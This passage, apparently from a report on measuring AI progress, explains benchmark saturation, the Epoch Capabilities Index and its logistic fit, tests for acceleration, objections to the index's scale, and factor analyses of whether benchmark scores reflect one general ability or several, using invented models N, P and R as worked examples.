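Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, also adds computation. Wei and colleagues report that on one set of maths problems it beat ordinary prompting only for models with around 100 billion parameters or more. A trend measured with chain-of-thought prompting will therefore look steeper than one measured without it.

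Suppose P scored 41% on terminal tasks at its usual setting but would score 49% with as much computation per task as N used. Then 8 points of N's 17-point gain would come from the extra computation and 9 from the model. Only the 9 points would be evidence that models are getting more capable with a given amount of computation, though someone who only wants the work done may not care about the difference.

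### Tasks that improve in jumps

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3's three-digit addition is an example. Accuracy was below 1% for the six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, then 8.4% and 80.4% for the two largest, so extrapolating from the first six would have predicted almost no progress.

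The scoring may be part of the reason. Suppose an answer has four digits and a model gets each digit right with probability $q$, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability $q^4$, so if $q$ rises from 0.55 to 0.95, the score rises from 9% to 81%. Below 0.55, the model could improve a good deal with little effect on the score, because an answer with three correct digits out of four gets no credit.

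Wei and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to the right answer on six tasks with sudden jumps. That measure improved even among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they consider the scoring rule at best an incomplete explanation of the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where partial credit isn't an issue, and the probability measure doesn't predict when a jump will come.

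If both N and P scored near zero on a benchmark, the ability it tests may still have improved. N's 45-point gain on abstract puzzles might be a sudden jump, and if so, the next model will probably not repeat it.

### Why two models don't give a rate

Comparing N with P shows the direction and rough size of the improvement, but not its speed, because the rate also depends on when the models were released. If P came out a year before N, the average gain is 17.6 points a year. If N was ready three months before its release but its developer held it back for testing, releasing it when it was ready would have made the rate about 23 points a year.

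Comparing only two models also can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, since a straight line fits any two points. A third model gives some indication, but it takes several more to separate a change of pace from noise. Even the GPT-3 series, with eight models, has nothing between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so it can't show where in that range a jump occurred. Comparing those eight models also measures the gain from increasing model size, rather than progress per year.

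N's developer could extend the comparison by running P's predecessors on the same ten benchmarks. This works until the older models score near zero or the newer ones score near the maximum. On HellaSwag, for example, GPT-3 scored 79.3% in 2020 and GPT-4 later scored 95.3%, close to the human score of 95.6%.

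## Measuring a trend when the benchmarks change

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so running P's predecessors on N's ten benchmarks would extend the comparison by only a few years. Once a benchmark saturates, developers move to harder tests, and testers have little reason to run older models on the new ones. As a result, models from different years rarely have scores on the same tests.

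The table below shows this for three mathematics benchmarks in Epoch AI's data. GSM8K has school-level word problems, OTIS Mock AIME has practice problems for a mathematics competition, and FrontierMath is the research-level set described earlier. Scores are percentages, and a dash means the data include no score.

| Model | Release | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 70 | – | – |
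| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92 | 1 | – |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | – | 6 | 0 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | – | 77 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | 91 | 27 |

Llama 2-70B and GPT-5 have no test in common, but GPT-4 shares one with each. This chain of shared tests connects the weakest model in the table to the strongest. A capability index uses many such chains to put all the models on one scale.

### From scores to a single scale

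Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the source of the earlier figures on how long a model stays in the lead. They predict the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When the two are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ controls how fast scores rise as capability increases. It is steep when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard and shallow when the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%.

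In this model, the log-odds of the predicted score are $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$, so the gap in log-odds between two models on a benchmark is the gap in their capabilities multiplied by the benchmark's slope, $\alpha_b$. Log-odds gains on different benchmarks are therefore on the same scale only after each is divided by its benchmark's slope. N gained 1.49 over P in log-odds on contest maths and 0.69 on terminal tasks. If the slopes of those benchmarks were 3 and 1.4, both gains would correspond to a rise in capability of about 0.5.

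The same arithmetic links models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scored 30% on an old benchmark, a new model scored 70% on a new one, and a third model scored 80% on the old benchmark and 20% on the new one. In log-odds, the third model is 2.23 ahead of the old model on the old benchmark, and the new model is 2.23 ahead of the third on the new benchmark. If both benchmarks have a slope of 2, each step is about 1.12 units of capability, and the new model is 2.23 units above the old one.

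In this example, the whole comparison depends on the third model's two scores. If that model had trained on the old benchmark's questions, its score there would be too high and the estimated distance between the other two models would be too large. Real data contain many overlapping chains of comparisons, so a single bad score matters less.

### The data and the anchor

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions. The other scores came from outside sources, which often used different harnesses for different models. Where a model had several results on one benchmark, the researchers kept the highest. They left out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks, as well as systems built for one benchmark, such as the specialised coding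 agents entered for SWE-bench Verified.

The fit estimates 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes in a few seconds. The software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

The scores don't determine where zero is or how large a unit is. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every slope. The researchers therefore fix the scale by choosing one benchmark, WinoGrande, as an anchor and setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

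Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 2.6 is not twice as capable as one at 1.3. Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those models score 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 points on the public scale.

Newer models come out higher even though the fit doesn't use release dates or training computation, so the trend isn't built into the method. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier, meaning the models with the highest value at their release, rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

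They also compared the index with METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that models complete half the time. A straight line between a model's capability and the logarithm of its time horizon explained 85% of the variation. Single benchmarks did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. This suggests the index captures something that also matters on tasks outside the 38 benchmarks.

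### What a gap of 0.14 looks like

The paper estimates a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5 and 2.51 for o3, both at high effort. The table shows what that gap would mean on three invented benchmarks.

| Difficulty $D$ | Slope $\alpha$ | Predicted score, GPT-5 | Predicted score, o3 | Gap (from unrounded scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 87.5% | 82.2% | 5.3 points |
| 3.2 | 2 | 25.0% | 20.1% | 4.9 points |
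| 0 | 1.5 | 98.2% | 97.7% | 0.4 points |

For the first line, the calculation for GPT-5 is $\sigma(3 \times 0.65) = \sigma(1.95)$, or 87.5%, and for o3 it is $\sigma(3 \times 0.51) = \sigma(1.53)$, or 82.2%.

The difference in capability is the same in all three lines, but on the easiest benchmark it amounts to less than one question in 200. A reader who saw only that benchmark would conclude that progress had stopped. Even the 5.3-point gap could be mistaken for noise, since by the simple formula a benchmark would need about 340 questions for that gap to be statistically significant. The index can detect smaller differences than a single benchmark can because it combines many benchmarks.

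At 0.55 units a year, 0.14 units is about three months of progress at the frontier. OpenAI released the two models just under four months apart.

The curve is also flat at the bottom, which makes the difficulty of very hard benchmarks hard to estimate. If every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, the scores show that it is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason.

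### Using residuals to describe a mixed profile

Two models with the same index value can have very different strengths. The residual, which is a model's actual score minus the score its index value predicts, shows where they differ.

Suppose a fit gives N and R a capability of 2.6 and P a capability of 2.2. Suppose also that abstract puzzles have a difficulty of 2.52 and terminal tasks have a difficulty of 2.35, both with a slope of 2.

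| Benchmark | Model | Predicted | Actual | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | N | 54 | 63 | +9 |
| Abstract puzzles | R | 54 | 45 | −9 |
| Abstract puzzles | P | 35 | 18 | −17 |
| Terminal tasks | N | 62 | 58 | −4 |
| Terminal tasks | R | 62 | 66 | +4 |
| Terminal tasks | P | 43 | 41 | −2 |

N and R are equal overall, but N does better than expected on puzzles and R does better than expected on terminal tasks. On abstract puzzles, where N holds the record, it gained 45 points over P. Based on the residuals, N's higher general capability accounts for 19 of those points, and the other 26 come from something specific to puzzles, perhaps a new technique or training on similar tasks. On terminal tasks, where N trails R, it gained 17 points over P, close to the 19 that the general trend predicts.

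Residuals contain sampling error too, so the small ones on terminal tasks could be noise. Residuals also depend on which other benchmarks are in the fit. If half of those benchmarks were puzzles, N's estimated capability would be higher and its residual on puzzles would be smaller.

Ho and colleagues found that the index predicted most benchmarks well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. Two exceptions were SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench, which uses images as well as text. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and less for images, and that Google does the reverse.

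Epoch AI publishes separate indices for some fields. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 160, but less well on other benchmarks. Field indices are easier to read than a list of residuals, but one may be based on as few as two benchmarks.

### The frontier from 2023 to 2026

The newest edition of the index uses data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026, so it doesn't include GPT-6 Astra. The table shows some of the models that had the highest value when they came out.

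| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
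| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The rise over three years is far larger than the uncertainty in any one model's score. The order of the top models is much less certain, because Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are within 1.5 points of each other, and the interval for each extends about 3 points either way.

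Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to other models. The frontier of reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since they first appeared in September 2024. The frontier of other models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. When GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, the reasoning line was already about 8 points above the other line. Extending the reasoning line to 3 September 2026 gives a predicted score of about 165 for a new frontier model, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171.

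Index values are best compared within a single edition. Epoch AI estimates all the values together, so a new model or benchmark can shift the value of a model whose own scores haven't changed. In an edition with data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 and GPT-5.2 had 152.0. In the September 2026 edition, Gemini 3 Pro has 153.1 and GPT-5.2 has 153.3. Comparing the older value for Gemini 3 Pro with the newer one for GPT-5.2 would put Gemini 3 Pro ahead by 0.7, which doesn't match the gap in either edition.

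### Did progress accelerate in April 2024?

To look for a change of pace, Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the frontier and estimated from the data where they meet. The best fit had a bend in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it, or 1.95 times as steep. This was just below the threshold of 2 that the researchers had set for declaring an acceleration.

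They also tested the method on synthetic data, where they knew the true trend. They simulated models, benchmarks and scores, with progress speeding up at a chosen date, and checked whether the method detected the change. At a moderate level of noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the period.

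With that many false alarms, a positive result isn't strong evidence. Suppose progress had a 20% chance of accelerating in a given period, and the method would detect 90% of real accelerations. Out of 100 such periods, it would report 18 real accelerations and about 30 false ones, so a reported acceleration would be real only 37% of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a positive result as a reason to investigate further.

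Epoch AI separately analysed 17 frontier models from December 2021 to December 2025. The slope rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, with the bend at 8 April 2024. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one was 1.3 to 3.1. The researchers then resampled the data 2,000 times, and in 90% of the samples two lines fit better than one on a measure that penalises extra parameters. This is better evidence for a change of pace than the first result, though both analyses use the same index.

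The date of the acceleration is much less certain. Its interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with their rise. The mismatch may arise because the two fitted lines have to meet. If the frontier jumped when reasoning models arrived, two connected lines might fit the jump best by bending earlier. Epoch AI also didn't test a smooth exponential curve, so a gradual acceleration may fit the data as well as a sudden one.

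The estimated rate also depends on the starting date. When Ho and colleagues included models from before 2023, for which they had few scores, their estimate fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year.

### Changing the set of benchmarks

The choice of benchmarks could affect the trend, just as it affects which model ranks first in a single table. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues dropped some of the benchmarks at random and refitted the index, and repeated this 100 times. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The upward trend therefore doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks.

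They also tested whether developers had inflated the index by training for certain benchmarks or reporting results selectively. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had published a score on it. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, nine of them optimized-for and ten not. Measured capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks.

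The paper calls this a sixth of a year of progress, but at 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth, or about two and a half months. Random divisions of the benchmarks often gave differences nearly as large. The probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance averaged 22% and ranged from 10% to 37%, depending on the anchor.

The test showed no significant sign of gaming, but with only 19 benchmarks it could easily have missed a moderate effect. A developer can also train on tasks that resemble a benchmark without publishing a score on it, which would raise scores in the second group. A gain of 0.12 units would leave the order of developers unchanged if they all made it, but if only one did, its model would gain almost as much as GPT-5's lead over o3. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more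 aggressively than other developers.

Selective reporting can also affect the index, because developers report some of the scores. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, since those results are published regardless of how well a model scores.

The index also depends on how people divide tasks into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

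### Lewis's objection to the scale

These checks all assume that one point on the index means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that, at least in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that nothing in the data establishes this.

Measuring a rate of progress requires a scale with equal intervals. Temperature in degrees Celsius has them, so it makes sense to ask whether a room is warming faster than it was an hour ago. Rankings don't, because the gap between first and second place may be larger or smaller than the gap between second and third. Lewis thinks that benchmark data provide only rankings.

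On this view, the equal intervals in the index come from the logistic curve its makers assumed. Under that curve, a rise from 88% to 98% on a benchmark is nearly five times as large as one from 50% to 60%. If capability rose linearly with the score, the two gains would be equal. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with cut-offs at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores as well as the logistic curve did, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

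Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem by itself, because a different curve would change the details of the graph more than its general shape. He thinks it matters more that the method uses the same basic curve for every benchmark, varying only its position and steepness. If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, the scores would rank the models but not determine the distances between them.

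His other main argument is that people design benchmarks to separate current models and those expected soon, so the tests change along with the models. If real progress slowed while new benchmarks became sensitive to smaller and smaller differences, scores on each new benchmark could still climb as quickly as before. The fit can distinguish this slowdown from steady progress only by relying on the assumed curve.

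Lewis applies this to the acceleration of 2024. Around the time reasoning models arrived, benchmark makers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which these models do best. The index may have risen faster partly because its benchmarks had shifted towards the new models' strengths. In his analysis, benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values.

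METR's time horizons also rose faster from 2024, but this may not be independent confirmation. METR combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and Lewis finds that progress speeds up at about the point where models move from the first set to the second. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look like an acceleration there too. METR also fits a logistic curve to its results. The index and time horizons may therefore share a distortion, which weakens the support that the index gets from their close match.

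This explanation is a plausible alternative to a real acceleration, but he calls it "far from conclusive". Newer benchmarks might have steeper slopes, and the fit might account for that correctly. Slopes might also look shallow on older benchmarks because most of the models tested on them scored near the top or bottom.

### Claims that survive the objection

The order of the models stays mostly the same whichever curve the researchers choose. A model that scores higher on every benchmark gets a higher value from any curve that rises with capability, so GPT-5 would come out above GPT-4. When two models each score higher on some benchmarks, as N and R do, their order can depend on the curve and the benchmarks chosen. The order of models only a point or two apart was already uncertain.

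The broad upward trend also holds. Frontier models in 2026 do well on benchmarks where frontier models in 2023 scored close to zero, and no plausible choice of curve would show a decline.

Claims about the rate of progress are weaker. "14 points a year" describes progress on this index, and a different curve would give a different pattern of fast and slow periods. Testing random subsets of the benchmarks doesn't answer this objection, because every fit used the same curve. Claims about acceleration are weaker still, because they compare gains from different periods, made at different parts of the scale.

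The same goes for comparisons between jumps. In the fit that included older models, Ho and colleagues put an early version of GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. That makes the second jump about 1.6 times as large as the first, although many people had found it less impressive. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis thinks the sizes of the jumps result largely from the assumed curve, so there may be no discrepancy to explain.

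Switching to ranks would not help. Lewis finds that index values and ranks correlate at about 0.97, but how fast ranks rise depends on how often developers release models. A developer that split one large upgrade into 100 small releases would produce many new first places without any extra progress. He prefers concrete questions, and considers economic indicators the least bad general measure because people already care about changes in employment or revenue.

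Even with index values for several years of models, N's developer could not show that the models were improving twice as fast this year as last.

### Four skills instead of one

A September 2026 version of the index uses four capabilities instead of one so that it can include people as well as models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single scale can't describe both groups because it requires one of the two benchmarks to be harder than the other for everyone.

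In the new version, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$g_b + (1-g_b)\;\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)$$

Here $\theta_{mk}$ is the model's level in skill $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much the benchmark depends on that skill, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $g_b$ is the score from random guessing. The researchers named each skill after the benchmarks that depend on it most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks) and legacy question-answering (older, mostly saturated tests).

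This version can describe a mixed profile directly. N might be ahead of R in fluid intelligence and behind in agentic capabilities, without either result appearing as a residual. This version also predicts scores left out of the fit much better than a one-skill version does.

But estimating four skills takes far more data, and only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. The average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, very different sets of skills explained the scores equally well, and repeated runs of the software produced different sets.

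The researchers dealt with this by adding two assumptions. They first required experts to be at least as good as average people in every skill, but the runs still produced different sets of skills. The second, weaker assumption was that each new model in a family, such as the successive Claude Opus models, is probably better than the one before, and more so if more time has passed. The data can override this if a new model clearly does worse. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four skills, but four of them still placed the human groups differently, which shifted the forecast dates for models overtaking people by months or even years.

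The second assumption makes a trend harder to measure. When a new model has few scores, its estimated skills will tend to be higher than its predecessor's partly because the researchers assumed they would be. This affects legacy question-answering most, because nobody has run the tests that best define it on current frontier models. The researchers therefore left this skill out of their forecasts.

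## Inferring the underlying ability from strong and weak results

A capability index, or a set of four skills, can describe N's strong and weak results but can't explain them. N scored above its predecessor P on all ten benchmarks and beat its rival R on five. N could be more able in general, its developer could have improved several unrelated skills, or its developer could have prepared it for these particular tests. Which explanation is true matters for tasks outside the table, which include nearly everything people use a model for.

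### Three explanations and their predictions

One explanation is a single general ability plus noise. A model's score on any task then depends on how able it is overall, how much the task draws on that ability, and chance. *AI Cartography* (2026), a study of how benchmarks relate to each other, writes this as

$$y_{ikj} = \lambda_{kj}\, g_i + \epsilon_{ikj}$$

where $y_{ikj}$ is the result of model $i$ on item $j$ of benchmark $k$, $g_i$ is the model's general ability, $\lambda_{kj}$ is how strongly the item depends on it, and $\epsilon_{ikj}$ is everything else.

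Another explanation is that models have several separate abilities. In the extreme version, $g_i$ becomes $f_{ik}$, a different ability for each benchmark, and these abilities are uncorrelated. *AI Cartography* calls this the naive assumption of many leaderboards. In a milder version, a few abilities, such as mathematics, coding and vision, each affect several benchmarks.

The remaining explanation is targeted training, in which the developer trains the model on tasks that resemble the published tests. Scores on those tests then rise more than the ability they are meant to measure.

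All three can produce a mixed profile, but they make different predictions about other tests:

| Observation | General ability | Separate abilities | Targeted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| N against P on the published rows | Gains nearly everywhere | Gains where the developer improved a skill | Gains where the developer prepared the model |
| N against R on the published rows | One model ahead throughout, apart from noise | Real strengths and weaknesses | Strengths on the tests that each developer prepared for |
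| A new test of a skill on which N leads | N leads again | N leads again | N's lead shrinks or disappears |
| A new test of an unrelated skill | Same order as elsewhere | Could go either way | Little or no gain over P |
| All models get the same preparation | Little change | Strengths and weaknesses remain | Leads due to preparation disappear |

The running table is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the general-ability explanation. N leads R by 18 points on abstract puzzles (2.6 standard errors) but trails by 7 on the expert exam (4.5 standard errors). If a single ability determined every score, the better model should lead on both, so one of these results would have to be due to sampling error. That might be true of the puzzle result, since N's developer chose the rows, but differences in harness or preparation seem just as likely.

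N's ten gains over P, by contrast, fit all three explanations.

### How closely benchmark scores agree

A rank correlation across many models measures how similarly two benchmarks order them. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means that a model's rank on one benchmark doesn't help predict its rank on the other.

Epoch AI computed rank correlations between the benchmarks in its database, keeping only a set in which every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. (A methods note on the same page has these two figures the other way round.) If mathematics and coding were unrelated abilities, the cross-category figure should be much lower.

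Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose ten old models average about 30 on each of two benchmarks and ten new models average about 70, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. Even if the two benchmarks' scores are uncorrelated within each group, their correlation across all twenty models is about 0.8.

Epoch AI warns about this effect. Its data for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Its data for Fiction.liveBench cover only models released since December 2024, so that ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. The figure of 0.73 is therefore a poor guide to how well benchmarks agree about N and R, which came out at about the same time.

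### Measuring the general factor

Principal component analysis summarises all the correlations at once. It looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then for a further sum, uncorrelated with it, that captures as much as possible of what remains. If every pair of $K$ benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

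With twelve benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, the first component accounts for 81% of the variance. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of reporting a high average correlation, and the same objection about release dates applies.

When a component like this accounts for much of the variation, researchers call it a general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found one that explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. They used factor analysis, a related method that tries to separate what benchmarks share from what is peculiar to each. They kept only one factor because no others passed parallel analysis, which tests whether a factor is larger than those that appear in random data of the same size.

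In the data behind Epoch AI's index, the first component accounted for a smaller share of the variance, about half. Its weights on the main benchmarks were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The analysis included tests of video understanding and computer use, which probably differ more from each other than the benchmarks with scores for over 100 models do. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models, so the exact share depends partly on that method.

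### "Claudiness"

The second component in the Epoch AI analysis was barely larger than random data would produce, but it had a recognisable pattern. It gave positive weights to tests of office work, computer use and a factory-building game, and negative weights to video questions, visual physics and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the essay's writer said the pattern was Claude. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

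The writer named the component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Ho and colleagues tentatively drew a similar conclusion from the residuals of their index.

The essay then describes two worlds that could explain why one dimension captures so much of the variance. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities that each require separate work, but developers improve them all at the same time because customers want all of them.

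AI history has examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict the next word of largely unfiltered web text, beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

The writer treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though that training might still improve other skills.

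In the contingent world, a developer has to fund every improvement on every benchmark, so broad progress will continue only as long as investment does. In the deep world, progress on familiar tasks will also bring progress on tasks that nobody trained for.

### Safety benchmarks with three factors

Factor analysis doesn't always find one dominant factor. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 models with complete scores on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%.

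They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The correlations between OR-Bench-Hard and two tests of refusal were between −0.67 and −0.77.

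The count of three factors is uncertain because another common version of parallel analysis kept only two. The benchmarks also measure behavior, and developers disagree about how cautious a model should be. No developer wants a model to be worse at mathematics, so capability scores are more likely to rise together. The study is useful here mainly because it shows that the method can detect several dimensions when models differ in several ways.

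### Two tests that disagree

Even on capability benchmarks, the number of abilities depends on how researchers look for them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026 in which one operator had run every model. He asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and tasks with several steps, measure something that eight academic ones don't. His main analysis used the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve. (A configuration is a model at one effort setting, so the same model can appear more than once.)

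In the structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. The first component accounted for as much variance as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks, and the second for only 0.9, less than the 1.6 or so expected from random data. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks loaded together on one of them, but that factor was strongly correlated with the other two.

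Zhu tested whether several factors predict a model's score on an economic benchmark better than one overall average does. He left out one benchmark at a time and predicted the scores on it from the other eleven. The average explained 77% of the variation in the left-out scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically significant, and it also appeared on average for the academic benchmarks.

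Both results can be true because parallel analysis keeps a new factor only if it accounts for a good deal of shared variance, particularly with only 96 configurations, while a small, consistent pattern is enough to improve a prediction. Zhu concludes that one index captures most, but not all, of the differences between models, so leaderboards should also report each benchmark separately.

The predictive result has two weaknesses. It held for linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees. And when Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. He acknowledges that leaving out all four at once would have been a stricter test.

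Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, also found that they could predict scores better by assuming several underlying abilities rather than one. They gave 65 models nearly 110,000 questions from 163 tasks. From a model's answers to just 16 well-chosen questions, their method predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 points. The method combines a general ability, which affects every question, with several narrower ones.

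If 16 answers reveal that much, the tasks must have a lot in common. But most of these models don't use explicit reasoning, and the unseen tasks come from existing benchmarks that developers could have prepared for.

Zhu is also cautious about the number of factors, citing earlier studies that found three in 27 tasks and eight in 44 benchmarks. Those studies used different models and different rules for when to stop adding factors. A reader can't treat "one ability" or "eight abilities" as a fact about models in general without knowing which rule produced it.

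### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor, which he calls G, peaked in 2023 and early 2024 and has weakened since. He grouped models by release date and analysed their scores on four benchmarks within each group. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. On this view, developers have begun to specialise.

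The 64% is very weak evidence, and Krakauer himself says that four models are too few to confirm a change. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so even with random scores the first component must explain at least a third of the variance, and it usually explains much more. When he added the models one by one to a single sample, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

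Saturation might also weaken the factor, even if models haven't specialised. The four benchmarks include GSM8K and MMLU, on which the strongest models of late 2024 scored close to the maximum, and noise on one saturated benchmark doesn't correlate with noise on another.

Krakauer also removed G from the scores, after which seven of the ten correlations between five benchmarks turned negative, with a mean of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one, but removing G produces negative correlations automatically. When all five benchmarks have about equal weight, as they did here, each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero, so a model that scores above its prediction on one benchmark must score below it on others. If the benchmarks had nothing in common except G, the mean correlation would be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

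The individual pairs may still contain information. After he removed G, the correlation was 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate science, 0.53 between school mathematics and coding, and −0.80 between school mathematics and graduate science. This pattern might reflect a real difference between long reasoning and routine execution, but with only 19 models, it needs confirming on a larger sample.

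### What the general factor measures

A general factor might mostly reflect which models are newer or larger. Krakauer and Zhu each tested the effect of release date by predicting benchmark scores from it and analysing only what it didn't explain. For Krakauer's five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. For Zhu's twelve, the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range for that drop included zero. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's first factor.

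So a large general factor remains among models of the same age. Newer models also contain real improvements, as Zhu points out, so adjusting for date removes some genuine ability along with the trend. For choosing between models, he recommends comparing those released at about the same time, as N and R were.

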